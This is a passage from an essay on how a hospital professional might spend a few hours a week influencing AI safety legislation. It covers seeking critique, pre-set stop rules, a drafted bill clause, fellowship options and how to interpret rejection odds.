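In the second month she looks for colleagues. She sends her two-page document to a hospital statistician, two people who test AI models for a living, and a member of the committee's staff, and asks each what is wrong with it. This is more useful than asking whether they like it, and easier for a stranger to answer. If one of the testers agrees to work with her, she gains someone who can correct her mistakes and who will notice if she stops. Young people in Thompson's study who weren't involved in climate action often said they didn't know what to do or didn't know anyone who took part. Having a specific document gives her a reason to approach people already doing the work.

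She also decides at the start when she will stop or change course. People find this hard to do later. The psychologist Barry Staw showed in 1976 that business students put more money into a failing division of a company if they had chosen to invest in it themselves. If-then plans may help here too. Marlone Henderson, Gollwitzer and Oettingen (2007) found that people who had planned how to respond to disappointing results were better at abandoning a failing strategy. Her plan might look like this:

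| When | Task | She continues if | She changes course if |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of month 1 | Write two pages on three safety reports | The companies left a gap that a law could close | There is no gap, or she can't understand the reports |
| End of month 2 | Get criticism from four people | At least one who knows the field thinks the point matters | They show that the idea wouldn't work for AI |
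| End of month 4 | Send the committee evidence, with a draft clause | Staff ask questions or request changes | They say that the bill can't include it |
| End of month 6 | Offer the clause to her association or another state | Someone with a part in drafting a law wants to use it | Nobody does, so she chooses a new question |

She also sets a rule that if the work makes her sleep badly for two weeks, she will take two weeks off, and if that doesn't help, she will see her doctor. Reading the news doesn't count towards her ten hours.

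Silence from the committee in the fourth month would be harder to interpret than a refusal, since staff may use her clause without telling her. She can ask them or read the next draft of the bill. If she still can't tell, she can reasonably move on, but she shouldn't conclude that citizens can't influence the law. Weick thought that people can more easily see what went wrong when they fail at something small, and that they tend to lose faith in everything when they fail at something enormous.

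By the sixth month she may want to do more. She could take a part-time online course from an organisation such as BlueDot Impact, or apply for part-time mentored research through a programme such as SPAR. Full-time fellowships, such as those at MATS for AI safety research and at GovAI for policy, are a more direct route to a new career, but they reject most applicants.

A rejection from one of these would be weaker evidence against her ability than she might fear. Suppose 1,000 people apply for 50 places and 200 of them could do the work well. Even if the selectors make no mistakes, they must reject 150 of those 200. An applicant who knows nothing else about her chances should put the probability that she is one of the 200 at 20% before the decision and about 16% (150 out of 950) after a rejection. Written comments on her two pages from someone who tests AI models would be much better evidence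 of her ability.

The same numbers should make her cautious if she is accepted. When so many able people compete for a place, most of what she achieves there might have happened without her, because the next person on the list would have done similar work. She adds more where her experience is rare. That may mean staying at her hospital and remaining someone a committee can ask how drug trials go wrong, which would also let her find out whether she can help without giving up her salary.

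She might also learn early that she isn't needed for this task. If the committee's staff tell her in the sixth week that the bill already requires companies to declare their limits in advance, she will have spent about 60 hours and have 200 left for a question nobody has answered.
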